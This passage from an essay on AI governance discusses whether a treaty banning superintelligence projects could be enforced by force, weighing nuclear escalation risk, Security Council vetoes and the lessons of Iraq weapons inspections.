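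Treaty enforcement could be less dangerous than unilateral sabotage because every government would know in advance what might lead to an attack, and inspectors could examine a suspicious site before any state used force. A treaty with many members would also make it harder for the targeted state to claim that a single rival was using safety as an excuse.

However, a country with nuclear weapons might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war, whatever the treaty said. If each attack had a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, ten attacks would carry a total risk of about 40 per cent. The case for force therefore depends heavily on the threat working so well that members rarely have to carry it out.

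The Security Council also could not authorise force against the United States or China, because each can veto its resolutions. In practice, the treaty's members would probably enforce it only against weaker states, as governments have done with nuclear programmes.

Iraq shows how enforcement can go wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors, who found and destroyed a great deal. But Iraq obstructed them, and the United States and Britain were never sure it had complied. They bombed Iraq in 1998 and invaded in 2003 over programmes it had already abandoned. When they invaded, inspectors were back in the country and had asked for more time.

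People who disagree about the danger of superintelligence will also disagree about the use of force. Someone who thinks a forbidden project has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone may accept a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war to stop it, but someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent will not. If the American and Chinese governments both believed the higher figure, neither would want to build superintelligence, and they would need force mainly against others. If only one government believed it, its threats to bomb the other's data centres would create the danger of war that the treaty was meant to remove.
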